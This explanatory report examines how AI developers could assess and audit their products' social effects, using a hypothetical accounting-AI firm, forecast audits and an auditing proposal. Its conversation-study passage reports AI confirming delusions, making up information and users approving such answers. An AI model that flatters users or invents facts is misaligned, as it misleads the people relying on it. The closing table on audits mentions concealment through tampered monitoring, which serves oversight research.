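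Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that published the paper, describes a drastic proposal: a temporary moratorium on AI agents to let knowledge recover, then a permanent cap on their accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi reply that companies have no incentive to make their own products worse and that an international cap would be very hard to enforce. They prefer better ways of pooling what people know, which always helps in the original model too.

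Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can add to common knowledge. It already does so in structural biology, mathematics and weather prediction. It can also make human effort more productive, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues find that AI-generated knowledge keeps the stock of common knowledge above zero, but that their other conclusions hold unless it can fully replace human effort.

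In the example, where people add only 3 units a year, AI would have to add just over 1 unit a year to prevent the collapse, but 7 to keep the stock at 100. AI could well add more than that in mathematics. In accounting, much of the useful knowledge is about the mistakes clients typically make, and AI would learn it only if someone recorded the cases. Fennimore could help by publishing anonymised examples of errors its model finds.

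How much people reduce their effort is just as important, and Kallel and El Louadi note that the original paper doesn't measure it. Licensing and legal liability give accountants reasons to keep learning, and hobbyist programmers face neither. According to the Stone Center, AI would erode knowledge in professions with mandatory training but not eliminate it.

Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model treats each generation as a group of identical people and leaves out the overlap between generations. Older people can pass on what they know even if the young study less. The objection is reasonable, but less reassuring if accountancy firms stop hiring trainees, because older accountants would have nobody to teach.

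The clearest evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite research that found questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. This fits the model, but programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats and company websites. A better test would be whether AI advice eventually gets worse in fields where people have stopped sharing what they learn. Under the model, it should, while people who expect AI and human knowledge to grow together would predict the opposite.

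In a follow-up paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that, in their model, replacing several specialised AI systems with one global system makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject. Specialised systems that learn from local or topic-specific data improve learning in every version of the model. Fennimore's assessment of alternatives could therefore compare a specialised accounting model with a general one.

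### Evidence from conversations

Researchers have begun to measure one part of these arguments, which is how often people hand over their judgement to AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude to analyse 1.5 million conversations that people had with it during a week in December 2025. They looked for three risks:

- False beliefs: the AI confirms a delusion, for example, or makes up information.
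- Borrowed values: the user relies on the AI to decide what is right or wrong.
- Delegated actions: the user lets the AI make or script personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner.

Claude rated each risk as absent, mild, moderate or severe. It rated the risk of false beliefs as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe ratings for the other two risks were rarer, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

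These figures measure the potential for harm. For example, someone who asks Claude whether to leave her husband may have thought the decision through and agree with the answer. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that people had actually adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they found signs that people had acted against their own values. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following AI advice may never go back and say so.

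The ratings are also imprecise. Claude's ratings were within one level of human raters' in more than 95% of test cases, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Because the rates are so low, a few such errors could change the result considerably. Ideally, outsiders would repeat the analysis, since two of the lead researchers worked at Anthropic and two others helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

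In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The kind of people who give feedback may have changed, so this doesn't prove that the problem is growing. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with these risks more often than average. A developer therefore can't treat user satisfaction as evidence that its product doesn't impair people's judgement, and training a model to win approval could make the problem worse.

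The study covers individual users of a consumer product, so it provides little evidence about institutions. For example, a tax inspector could accept every recommendation from an AI in conversations that look ordinary. Anthropic still lists as an open question whether anyone can measure large-scale changes in beliefs, writing style and problem-solving from many people using the same AI.

### Turning a scenario into indicators

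Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking disempowerment with measures for the economy, culture and the state, such as AI's share of widely read and watched content. These measures would suit a national statistics office better than a single developer. Fennimore needs a narrower scenario, with something to measure at each step. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) offers a useful format, a flowchart in which widespread AI use displaces workers until people can't afford to live.

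Suppose that by 2040, AI prepares and checks most company accounts, and a shopkeeper who gets a wrong tax bill can't find anyone able to correct it. The table breaks this scenario into six steps. The levels are invented, and a real assessment would have to justify each one.

| Step | Indicator | Level that would change the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Firms let AI prepare accounts alone | Share of accounts that nobody edits before filing | Above 50% |
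| Auditors and tax offices let AI check them | Share of checks in which AI makes the first decision | Above 50% |
| Fewer people can check accounts themselves | Share of planted errors that third-year trainees find without AI | 20% lower than before the release |
| Human reviewers approve whatever AI recommends | Share of deliberately wrong recommendations that reviewers reject | Below 80% |
| Businesses can't get mistakes corrected | Share of test appeals, each with a known error, that succeed within 90 days | Below 90% |
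| Offices can't go back | Share of normal work that an office completes in a trial week without AI | Below 50% |

Planting errors in an AI's work is a better way to test whether reviewers still check it carefully than counting how often they overrule the AI. Reviewers might overrule it less because they have stopped checking carefully or because it makes fewer mistakes. If they also miss the planted errors, the first explanation is more likely.

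Fennimore should say in advance what it would do when an indicator reaches its threshold. If reviewers rejected too few wrong recommendations, for example, it could make the model hide its answer until the reviewer had recorded one. It should also explain how its forecast would change. If each of six steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole scenario has a 26% chance. After the first three steps have happened, the chance rises to 51%. The 80% figures would be guesses, but readers could replace them with their own.

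The assessment also needs to specify what evidence would show that the scenario is wrong. Following Jedlička's criticism, Fennimore could watch for resistance, such as laws that require a person to audit accounts, or customers who pay extra for a human accountant. The assessment should also report how many errors remain in the final accounts. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI is competent and serves their interests. If AI catches many more errors than accountants did, and shopkeepers win their appeals, the loss of some skills may be acceptable.

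Fennimore could measure the first step from its own records, but would need help from tax offices and accountancy firms for most of the others. The indicators would also reflect the effects of rival models, so Fennimore would have to estimate its own contribution separately.

### Present harms and distant ones

Some critics want developers to spend less time on scenarios for 2040. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated systems. The group argues that talk of AGI draws attention and money away from harms that are already happening, such as discrimination by algorithms and poor conditions for the workers who train AI. The group also argues that such talk suits AI companies, which can look responsible by studying distant risks that don't threaten their current profits.

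They also object to the arithmetic behind some arguments about the long term. In these arguments, even a 1% chance of a disaster outweighs any harm to people alive now if the disaster would affect countless future generations. The 1% is a personal judgement about an event with no precedent, though it looks scientific.

These are real dangers for an impact assessment. Fennimore could write forty pages about 2040 and one paragraph about the customers whose tax returns it got wrong last year. But AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously and objects to AGI as the sole focus. One of the dangers it thinks others neglect is itself long-term. Human rights violations could weaken democracy until society can no longer deal with larger threats.

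One document can cover both known harms and long-term scenarios, provided it doesn't combine them into a single score that lets huge hypothetical numbers outweigh everything else. Fennimore could report known harms first, with the number of people affected and what it has done for them, and then require every long-term scenario to include at least one indicator it can measure this year. The test appeals in the table would serve both purposes, because a shopkeeper who can't get a wrong tax bill corrected already has a problem, regardless of what happens by 2040.

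Staff time would still be limited, and a developer might prefer to spend it on more distant, less embarrassing subjects. Fennimore could reduce this risk by letting the people it consults, including bookkeepers and small businesses, help choose which effects to investigate.

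## How past impact assessments and forecasts compared with what happened

Environmental assessments have existed for more than fifty years, so researchers have been able to compare their predictions with what happened. Forecasts of job losses also have a track record, and AI developers have published statements about their models' social effects since 2019. The people who checked these predictions couldn't judge a large share of them right or wrong.

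### Environmental predictions

The political scientist Paul Culhane and his team did one of the most thorough audits, which he describes in a chapter of Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). They read 29 US impact statements from the 1970s, on projects such as dams, highways, nuclear plants and housing, and found 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter of the forecasts contained a number, about two-thirds used only words, and only one gave a numerical probability.

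The team then looked for evidence on 239 of these effects in agency records and 120 interviews. Of the forecasts, 65 were close to what happened, and another 64 were consistent with it mainly because they were so vague. Only 15 were plainly wrong. The rest fell in between, including 35 that got the direction right but not the size. The interviews turned up just three effects that the statements had missed completely.

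One of the vague forecasts, about new apartment blocks in St Paul, Minnesota, was that the school system had "sufficient capacity to handle additional students". The forecast would have been right whether the nearest school lost pupils or doubled in size. Culhane defends it as common sense, because enrolment was already falling. That is fair, since some effects don't need a number. But if Fennimore wrote that the profession "has the capacity to absorb displaced bookkeepers", that would be consistent with ten lost jobs or a hundred thousand.

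One plainly wrong forecast came from the US Army Corps of Engineers, which expected larger tankers to use a channel near Boston once it was deepened. This was the main economic reason for the project. The work went ahead, but the number of deep ships fell from between 30 and 50 a year to between 15 and 25, because the power station that had received most of them closed its wharf at about the same time. The engineers knew which ships could use the deeper channel, but they didn't know what their customers would do. Most predictions about AI's effects on society depend on customers in the same way.

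Two later audits dealt with vague predictions differently. In an Australian audit published in 1991, Ralf Buckley tested only predictions with numbers. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) covers British projects and counts the predictions that nobody could test.

| Audit | Predictions examined | Vague or untestable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culhane, United States | 239 | 64 fitted mainly because they were vague | 65 close, 15 plainly wrong, 95 in between |
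| Buckley, Australia | Quantified, testable predictions only | Left out from the start | Average accuracy of 44%, where 100% is an exact match |
| *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, United Kingdom | 865 | 377 | 383 accurate or nearly so, 105 inaccurate |

In the British figures, 79% of the testable predictions were roughly right, but only 44% of all the predictions were both testable and roughly right. Buckley's figure is also 44%, but this is a coincidence, because he measured how close each predicted number came to the actual one. He also found that predictions were less accurate when the effect turned out worse than expected (33%) than when it was as expected or milder (53%).

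Newer reviews have similar findings. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, describes the evidence on accuracy as mixed. Assessors rarely miss an effect altogether but often overestimate or underestimate its size. They also tend not to report their uncertainty, partly to appear confident and avoid challenge. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* adds that assessors mostly rely on their own professional judgement to decide which effects are significant, and explain little of their reasoning.

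### Promised safeguards and promised benefits

Culhane found that agencies generally kept their promises to limit harm. Of the 35 promises he checked, 22 matched the outcome closely. For example, the Corps promised to keep vibration from blasting near Boston below 0.5 inches per second at the nearest building, because petroleum tanks stood close by. It hired a consultant to measure every blast, and only one reading exceeded the limit, by 0.03. (A small child jumping on a carpet in the same house produced 0.52.)

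Safeguards can fail even when they are in place. *Importance of Improved Geology and Geochemistry to Improving the Environmental Impact Statement* (Maest and Kuipers, 2007) reviewed water-quality predictions for 71 American mines and compared them with outcomes at 25. Mining caused breaches of water standards at 76% of the 25. According to the campaign group Earthworks, which summarises the same research, every mine was predicted to comply, and the safeguards failed at 64% of those studied in detail. The researchers selected the 25 as case studies, so the rate for all mines could differ. Fennimore should therefore report separately whether it paid for trainee posts and whether those trainees learned to check accounts.

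Mine developers also have a reason to overstate benefits, since promised jobs and tax revenue help them win approval. In *Years late and millions short*, Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) audited three coal mines in British Columbia and found that only 59% of the forecast jobs and 34% of the forecast tax revenue had materialised.

*Does regulation delay mines?* (2024) extends the audit to 27 mines in the province. Where data existed, output was on average 77% below forecast and employment 88% below (the paper's abstract gives 82%). The shortfalls are this large mainly because 13 of the mines never opened. Among mines that did operate, output and employment both fell short by about half, although the employment figure rests on only four mines. The audit counts only the years in which a mine was originally due to operate. If a mine opened eight years late, the audit records zero for those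 years and leaves out any years the mine ran past its planned closing date, so the shortfall over a mine's whole life could be smaller.

Falling commodity prices and other economic problems were the most common reasons for delay. Companies publicly blamed regulation in only 3 of the 20 cases in which a mine opened late or not at all. *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector* (Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey, 2025) reports that the forecasts were usually single figures that left out the risk of a fall in prices. Companies don't have to report how many people their mines employ, and no government agency compares the forecasts with the results, so regulators have no record to consult when another company promises jobs.

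### Forecasts of lost jobs

In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), the Princeton economist Alan Blinder ranked 817 occupations by how easily companies could move the work abroad. He estimated that 22% to 29% of US jobs were or would become "potentially offshorable" within a decade or two. He said he wasn't estimating how many jobs would actually move, and that the number would be much smaller.

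*Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek, 2019) compared Blinder's offshorability rankings with job growth in 414 occupations over the following decade and found no relationship. According to press coverage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), 15 of the 26 occupations that Blinder had rated "highly offshorable" grew and 11 shrank, and together the 26 lost fewer than 200,000 jobs. The next tier of occupations gained more than 1.5 million jobs.

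Blinder's ranking did predict which occupations would have the largest increases in people working from home. He had correctly identified work that people could do at a distance, but many employers let Americans do it remotely instead of hiring abroad. An AI exposure score could similarly identify the jobs that will change without showing whether employers will cut them.

Adam Ozimek worked for Upwork, a website for hiring remote freelancers, so the result suited his employer. The result also can't show that offshoring had no effect. American programming jobs, for example, might have grown faster if companies had hired no programmers in India. Testing that would have required a count of the jobs that moved, and Blinder noted in 2007 that nobody had one. The consultancy Forrester forecast that 3.4 million service jobs would move abroad by 2015, but even such a specific forecast was hard to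 check without that count.

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), the most famous estimate of jobs at risk from computers, put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation, "perhaps over a decade or two". Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers judged 70 occupations by hand, then trained a statistical model on those judgements to rate 702. Like Blinder, they estimated what technology could do and did not predict how many jobs would disappear, a distinction that news reports often dropped.

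A 2013 estimate put the probability that accounting and auditing jobs were automatable at 94%. The number of accountants and auditors in the United States then rose from about 1.1 million in 2013 to about 1.4 million in 2023. This doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since its two-decade horizon runs to 2033 and today's AI models can do far more accounting than the software of 2013. But a planner who read the 94% as a forecast and closed an accounting course would have made a serious mistake.

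Risk scores of this kind have still been somewhat useful for ranking occupations. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021) used a later set of scores to examine 21 rich countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones, so a forecast of mass job losses, rather than slower growth, would have been wrong.

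Unlike Frey and Osborne, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment. *The Quality of BLS Projections* (Rosenthal, 1999) reviewed several decades of these projections and found that the Bureau usually got the broad direction of occupational trends right but tended to underestimate the amount of change.

The Bureau has made larger errors about the economy as a whole. Blinder quotes its projection that total employment would grow by 13% between 2004 and 2014. It grew by about 3% because of a severe recession, which the Bureau's method couldn't account for because it assumes something close to full employment in the final year. Fennimore could reduce this problem by forecasting accountants' share of all jobs as well as their number. A recession that cut every occupation by the same proportion would make the forecast of their number too high without changing their share.

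### Whether assessments change projects

Approval rates are a poor measure of how much environmental assessment influences projects. In British Columbia, authorities granted certificates to 33 mines between 1995 and 2022 and rejected five, which suggests that assessment rarely stops a project. But some companies may drop bad plans before applying, and others may change a plan to get it approved. The limit on blasting near Boston affected how the work was done without changing the project's approval.

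Researchers have long disagreed about how, if at all, impact assessments influence decisions. In the official account, a decision-maker reads the predictions and picks the best alternative. Ortolano and Shepard (1995) report the criticism that this account ignores politics, but they also credit assessment with forcing a "hard look" at the effects and helping the people involved to coordinate. According to Culhane, assessments may also have influence because agencies hire people who care about the environment, or because outsiders use the published document to scrutinise and oppose a plan.

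Culhane found so many vague forecasts that officials could hardly have used them to calculate the best option. He still thinks the process opened government agencies to close scrutiny by the public and other agencies, whether or not the documents contained many numbers.

Nobody had that power when the US government surveyed possible routes for a railway to the Pacific in the 1850s. In another chapter of the Environment Canada collection, Larry Thompson and Wayne Wetzel describe the surveys as an early form of environmental assessment. Jefferson Davis, the minister in charge and later the president of the Confederacy, recommended the southernmost route, which would have benefited the southern states. After a decade of argument, politicians chose a different route that the surveys had hardly covered. The reports contained nothing about the near-extinction of the bison, which became the railway's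 worst effect on wildlife.

More precise numbers don't necessarily have more influence on decisions. *Integrating Human Health into Environmental Impact Assessment* describes how San Francisco's health department built and validated a model of pedestrian injuries, but the city's planners dismissed the method as unproven. Arguments about a model can distract from a danger that is obvious without it. Fennimore's forecast of trainee posts might meet the same response, so Fennimore should also state the simple fact behind the model, such as how many of its customers have already stopped hiring.

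### Facebook in Myanmar

The best-known human rights assessment of a technology company, on Facebook in Myanmar, came too late for the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Facebook was the country's main source of online news, and people had used it for years to spread hatred of the Rohingya. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Facebook commissioned the assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) and published it in November 2018, 15 months after the campaign began.

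For *Human Rights Impact Assessment: Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), BSR interviewed about 60 people during two visits. It concluded that before that year Facebook hadn't done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. It recommended that Facebook adopt a company-wide human rights policy, enforce its content rules more strictly, and prepare for Myanmar's 2020 election.

Facebook adopted a human rights policy in 2021. It also employed about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers by late 2018, but it had begun hiring them before BSR's assessment came out, so the assessment can't explain all of the hiring. An assessment's influence is hard to isolate, just as a product's effects are. To show that an assessment changed something, researchers need to know what the company was already planning.

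An earlier assessment of Facebook's effects in Myanmar could have relied on existing warnings, without an exceptional forecast. *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, a Reuters investigation (Stecklow, 2018), reports that researchers and activists had warned the company repeatedly, and that in early 2015 it had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts. Facebook had no process requiring someone to answer the warnings before the number of users grew.

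### The NeurIPS experiment

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required every paper to include a "broader impact" statement covering its ethical aspects and future effects on society. The aim was to get researchers to think about consequences earlier. The requirement produced about 1,900 published statements, probably the largest set of social predictions that AI researchers have written.

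*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of 300 statements from the NeurIPS 2020 conference. Researchers discussed topics such as privacy, bias, jobs and the environment, but varied greatly in how specific they were about who would be affected and how. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) covered the statements from the whole conference and found that researchers discussed benefits more readily than harms. Some wrote that the question didn't apply to their work, which was often theoretical.

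Neither study checked whether the predicted effects happened, and for most statements nobody could have checked. A new method for training models faster might help doctors or an authoritarian government. Its inventors can't know which, so a statement that mentions both possibilities is accurate but doesn't help readers decide what to do.

The requirement also came too late to change much. Authors wrote the statement when they submitted a finished paper, and the conference had told them that reviewers wouldn't reject a paper solely because of it. Ashurst and colleagues conclude that such rules need better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion.

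In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory impact section with a checklist, which asked authors whether they had discussed possible negative effects and included questions about reproducibility and research ethics. The organisers wanted to bring responsible research practices together and give authors more freedom over where to discuss them. This suited theoretical papers, but it also made it easier to answer briefly. Because NeurIPS published the 2020 statements, other conferences can learn from them, which is an advantage over a private ethics review.

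### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI's first major statement on social effects accompanied GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The company held back the full version, warning that people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company then released larger versions in stages and worked with outside researchers to study the risks between releases.

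Four years later, the *GPT-4 System Card* (OpenAI, 2023) included a short section on economic effects. The table compares statements from the two documents and the original GPT-2 announcement with what happened.

| Statement | What happened | What would have made it testable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019): people could use language models for fake news, impersonation and spam | OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of such misuse of GPT-2 by November 2019; people later used stronger models for all three | A date, and a measure of how much |
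| GPT-2 (2019): language models will move onto personal devices and become easier to control | Both happened | A date, and a minimum level of ability |
| GPT-4 (2023): this model or later ones may automate certain jobs | Hiring of young workers weakened in some exposed occupations, but economists dispute how much AI contributed | Named occupations, numbers and a baseline |
| GPT-4 (2023): the model will affect even jobs that require years of education, such as legal services | Lawyers use such models, but the clearest signs of job losses are among beginners | Whether "affect" means more work, less work or different work |
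| GPT-4 (2023): applications built on the model will often solve harder tasks than the model alone | AI agents now do this routinely | A list of tasks and a date |

None of these statements was wrong, and the last was more perceptive than much of what economists wrote at the time. But by Culhane's standards, most would count as vague forecasts that the outcome was likely to fit. The system card also mentions call centres and coding as places where research had shown AI helping workers, and the Stanford payroll data later showed large declines among the youngest employees in both. The research was right about people who had jobs, but it didn't cover people still looking for one.

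The GPT-2 report had more influence because OpenAI tied it to the decision of when to release the full model. The company released the model in stages over nine months, and each stage provided evidence for the next. Outside partners found that people considered the model's text convincing and that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. But in August 2019, two recent graduates released their own copy of the full-sized model, so the delay gained OpenAI less time than it had planned. An assessment should include the developer's estimate of how long it can hold back a technology on its own.

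OpenAI asked forecasters how different ways of releasing GPT-4 might speed up competition between developers. They predicted that delaying the release another six months and publicising it less would each reduce this effect. The exercise was close to what an impact assessment should do, since it compared options the company controls. But OpenAI published no probabilities for these forecasts, so outsiders can't score them.

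### How far the comparison with AI holds

Forecasts were easiest to audit when they named a quantity and a place, and someone was already recording the outcome. The engineers near Boston could compare every blast with their limit. Researchers in British Columbia could usually find out how much a mine had produced, but often not how many people it employed. Al Bouchi and colleagues propose requiring each mine to publish a yearly comparison of forecasts and results in a public registry, using ranges instead of single figures. They expect that companies will forecast more carefully knowing that others will check. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it in the province.

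They also want forecasters to combine models with the record of similar mines. Anyone assessing a new mine in British Columbia can start from the fact that about half of the approved mines there never opened. Fennimore has no comparable group of past projects. It could look at how spreadsheets and tax software affected accountants, but those programs couldn't take over most of the job. Its own earlier AI models would be a closer match, but four or five are too few to show how often its forecasts fail.

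A dam also stays much as its engineers designed it, so an auditor can examine the same structure ten years later. Fennimore, by contrast, will probably replace its model within a year. Its assessment should therefore tie predictions to a level of ability and a pattern of use, such as "when half of small firms file accounts that nobody has edited", as well as to a product and a date.

Environmental auditors can often compare the affected area with somewhere else, as Culhane did with one school and the rest of St Paul. Auditors of Fennimore's model couldn't do this if every town got it in the same month. Outsiders also have less power over an AI developer. Opponents of the Red Chris copper mine in British Columbia took the government to court over its assessment, and judges agreed that it had been inadequate, but nobody could bring that case against a company that had written its assessment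 voluntarily.

Fennimore would have easier access to data than Culhane's team, which found adequate figures for only 53% of the effects it checked, years after the projects had finished. Fennimore can see every day how customers use its model. It could forecast what share of firms will, by next December, let the model file accounts without review, then publish the actual share in January. If Fennimore can't predict what its own customers will do in twelve months, readers have little reason to rely on its forecast of accounting jobs in fifteen years.

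## How an independent auditor could check an assessment

An auditor can check a lot about Fennimore's forecast of accounting jobs in 2041 on the day Fennimore publishes it, because the data, the calculations, the assumptions and any results that Fennimore left out already exist. Nobody can compare the forecast with the outcome until 2041.

### What there is to check

| What the auditor checks | Access needed | What a failure could look like |
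|---|---|---|
| Source data | Usage records, the rules for classifying them and the customer list, all in confidence | Fennimore reports that 12% of firms file accounts nobody has edited. The true figure is 30%, because it left out firms that reach the model through another company's software |
| Calculations | Code, inputs and earlier versions | Fennimore's own code gives a loss of 10% to 35% of trainee posts, but the published range is 5% to 15% |
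| Assumptions | The evidence for each one, internal forecasts, sales plans and interviews with staff | Fennimore assumes slow adoption in the assessment and fast adoption in its sales plan |
| Omissions | A list of every study begun, unpublished drafts, and staff who can speak without risking their jobs | Fennimore stopped a study of trainees after bad first-year results and never mentioned it |
| Outcomes | A dated copy of the forecast, later usage records, and figures from an independent source | Fennimore claims success after quietly changing its definition of an accountant |

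The auditor can test the source data by sampling. If Fennimore's software labels 30% of accounting sessions as unsupervised, accountants could read 400 randomly chosen sessions and estimate the true share to within about 4.5 percentage points. Sampling wouldn't reveal sessions missing from the records, so the auditor should also compare the records with data Fennimore keeps for another purpose, such as customer bills.

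Rerunning a calculation can reveal mistakes and altered results, but not a bad method. Rerunning the forecast that AI will raise productivity by 20% over ten years would give 20% again, even though treating the cost saving differently gives about 7%. The auditor therefore needs an economist as well as a programmer.

An auditor can test some assumptions without being good at forecasting, by comparing them with the company's internal plans. Suppose Fennimore publishes an assessment that assumes 10% of accountancy firms will let the model work unsupervised by 2029, but gave its board a sales plan that assumes 40%. If those firms cut a third of their trainee posts, about 3% of all trainee posts would be lost under the first assumption and about 13% under the second. The auditor can ask Fennimore to explain the discrepancy without knowing which figure is right.

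Omissions are the hardest to find because the auditor doesn't know what to ask for. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest drawing random samples from a company's logs, comparing its public documents with its private ones, and protecting or even paying whistleblowers. If the company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. So if Fennimore won't hand over its sales plan, the auditor should tell readers about the refusal rather than leave adoption out of the audit.

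A later auditor needs figures that Fennimore doesn't control in order to score the forecast against the outcome, using a measure such as the Brier score. Some may come from a California law that, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), now requires employers to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff. Those disclosures would have the same weaknesses as other employer counts of AI layoffs, so payroll records would be a better basis for grading the forecast.

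### How accountants handle forecasts

Accountants have checked companies' financial forecasts for decades under an international standard, ISAE 3400. The standard separates forecasts, which rest on what managers expect to happen, from projections, which rest wholly or partly on hypothetical assumptions. For example, a prediction of next year's sales is a forecast, while an estimate of what sales would be if a new factory opened is a projection. This is similar to the difference between a probability forecast and a scenario.

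For a forecast, the auditor checks whether the assumptions are unreasonable, whether the company calculated the results properly from them, and whether it disclosed every important assumption. For a projection, hypothetical assumptions need only suit the document's purpose, and the company must label them as hypothetical. If the company gives a range, it must explain how it chose the endpoints. An auditor who finds the assumptions clearly unrealistic should turn the job down or withdraw.

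When auditors examine a company's forecast, they usually reach a weaker conclusion about its assumptions than about its arithmetic. They say only that they found nothing to suggest the assumptions are an unreasonable basis for the forecast, but they can give a positive opinion that the company prepared the forecast properly from those assumptions. Their report also warns that actual results will probably differ from the forecast, perhaps by a lot. Auditors are not allowed to give an opinion on whether the forecast will come true.

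Under the same standard, a forecast shouldn't extend beyond the period for which managers have a reasonable basis for their assumptions. Fennimore could probably meet that test for trainee hiring in 2028. Its figure for accounting jobs in 2041 would have to be a projection, so the auditor could confirm little more than that it follows from assumptions Fennimore has disclosed. The auditor's conclusion is weakest for the years in which readers most need help, but it would still be useful because it would rule out several of the failures in the table.

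ISAE 3400 covers financial information. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which wrote it, published a broader standard in November 2024. This standard, ISSA 5000, covers reports on environmental and social matters, including a company's effects on other people. Specialists who aren't accountants can use it too. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, but auditors could adopt it earlier.

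ISSA 5000 offers two levels of assurance. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports finding nothing to suggest that the information is materially wrong. With reasonable assurance, the auditor does much more work and states that, in their opinion, the company prepared the information properly. For statements about the future, the auditor again examines the method, data, assumptions and disclosure, but doesn't vouch for the result.

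Either way, the auditor needs suitable criteria to judge the report against. Financial accounting has detailed standards for this, but nobody has written any for the societal effects of AI. ISSA 5000 allows a company to use criteria it has developed itself, provided they are suitable and readers can see them. Fennimore might choose criteria that mention jobs but not skills, and the auditor would have to decide whether that omission made the criteria misleading. A lenient auditor could accept the omission and publish a conclusion that doesn't mention it.

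Many readers would also take the conclusion to mean more than it does. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud but auditors promise much less. The gap would probably be wider for a document about 2041. A careers adviser who saw "Independently assured" on the cover could easily believe that an expert had confirmed the number of accounting jobs, so Fennimore should state next to the forecast what the auditor did not check.

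### Europe's platform audits

The European Union's Digital Services Act shows how such checks work in practice. It requires yearly assessments and audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The assessments must consider effects on elections, mental health, fundamental rights and children, and each company pays for its own audit.

The auditor has a right to the relevant data and premises and to answers from staff. It must not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, and its fee must not depend on the result. It gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The company then has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

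Companies published the first round of assessments and audits in late 2024. Many of the overall opinions were negative, even though auditors typically found that a platform had met most of its duties. Readers learn very little from the overall opinion, because a platform with one late report gets the same one as a platform with a dozen serious failures. Several auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. A firm may understandably worry about contradicting a regulator, but readers most wanted an independent view on those duties.

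The Centre for Democracy and Technology's European office and a network of other campaign groups analysed the first risk assessments in March 2025. They found that the assessments included too little about how the platforms' design creates risks, such as how a feed's algorithm selects what to show next. The assessments described many safeguards but gave few figures on whether they worked, and it was often unclear whom the companies had consulted. An auditor can confirm that a platform has a policy on teenagers' mental health, but needs a measure of their mental health to confirm that the policy helps.

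The act is also vague about what counts as an adequate assessment, and auditors start from benchmarks that the platform supplies. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok hadn't properly assessed how features such as endless scrolling could harm its users. By then the company had been through more than one yearly round of assessment and audit.

The duty to assess risks has had its clearest effect when the assessment was due before a launch. In April 2024 TikTok introduced an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first submitting the risk assessment that the EU's Digital Services Act requires for major new features. The European Commission opened a case, and by August TikTok had committed to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently. The regulator only had to show that the assessment was missing, which is much easier than showing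 that the app had harmed anyone.

### What AI auditors look at

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed proposal for auditing leading AI developers. Auditors would get secure access to a company's confidential information, verify its claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against relevant standards. The paper defines four levels of assurance. Its cost estimates are very rough.

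| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can detect | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents | Gaps between the documents and actual practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence, and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
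| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and important misstatements | Very sophisticated deception, for example through tampered monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including selective disclosure | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

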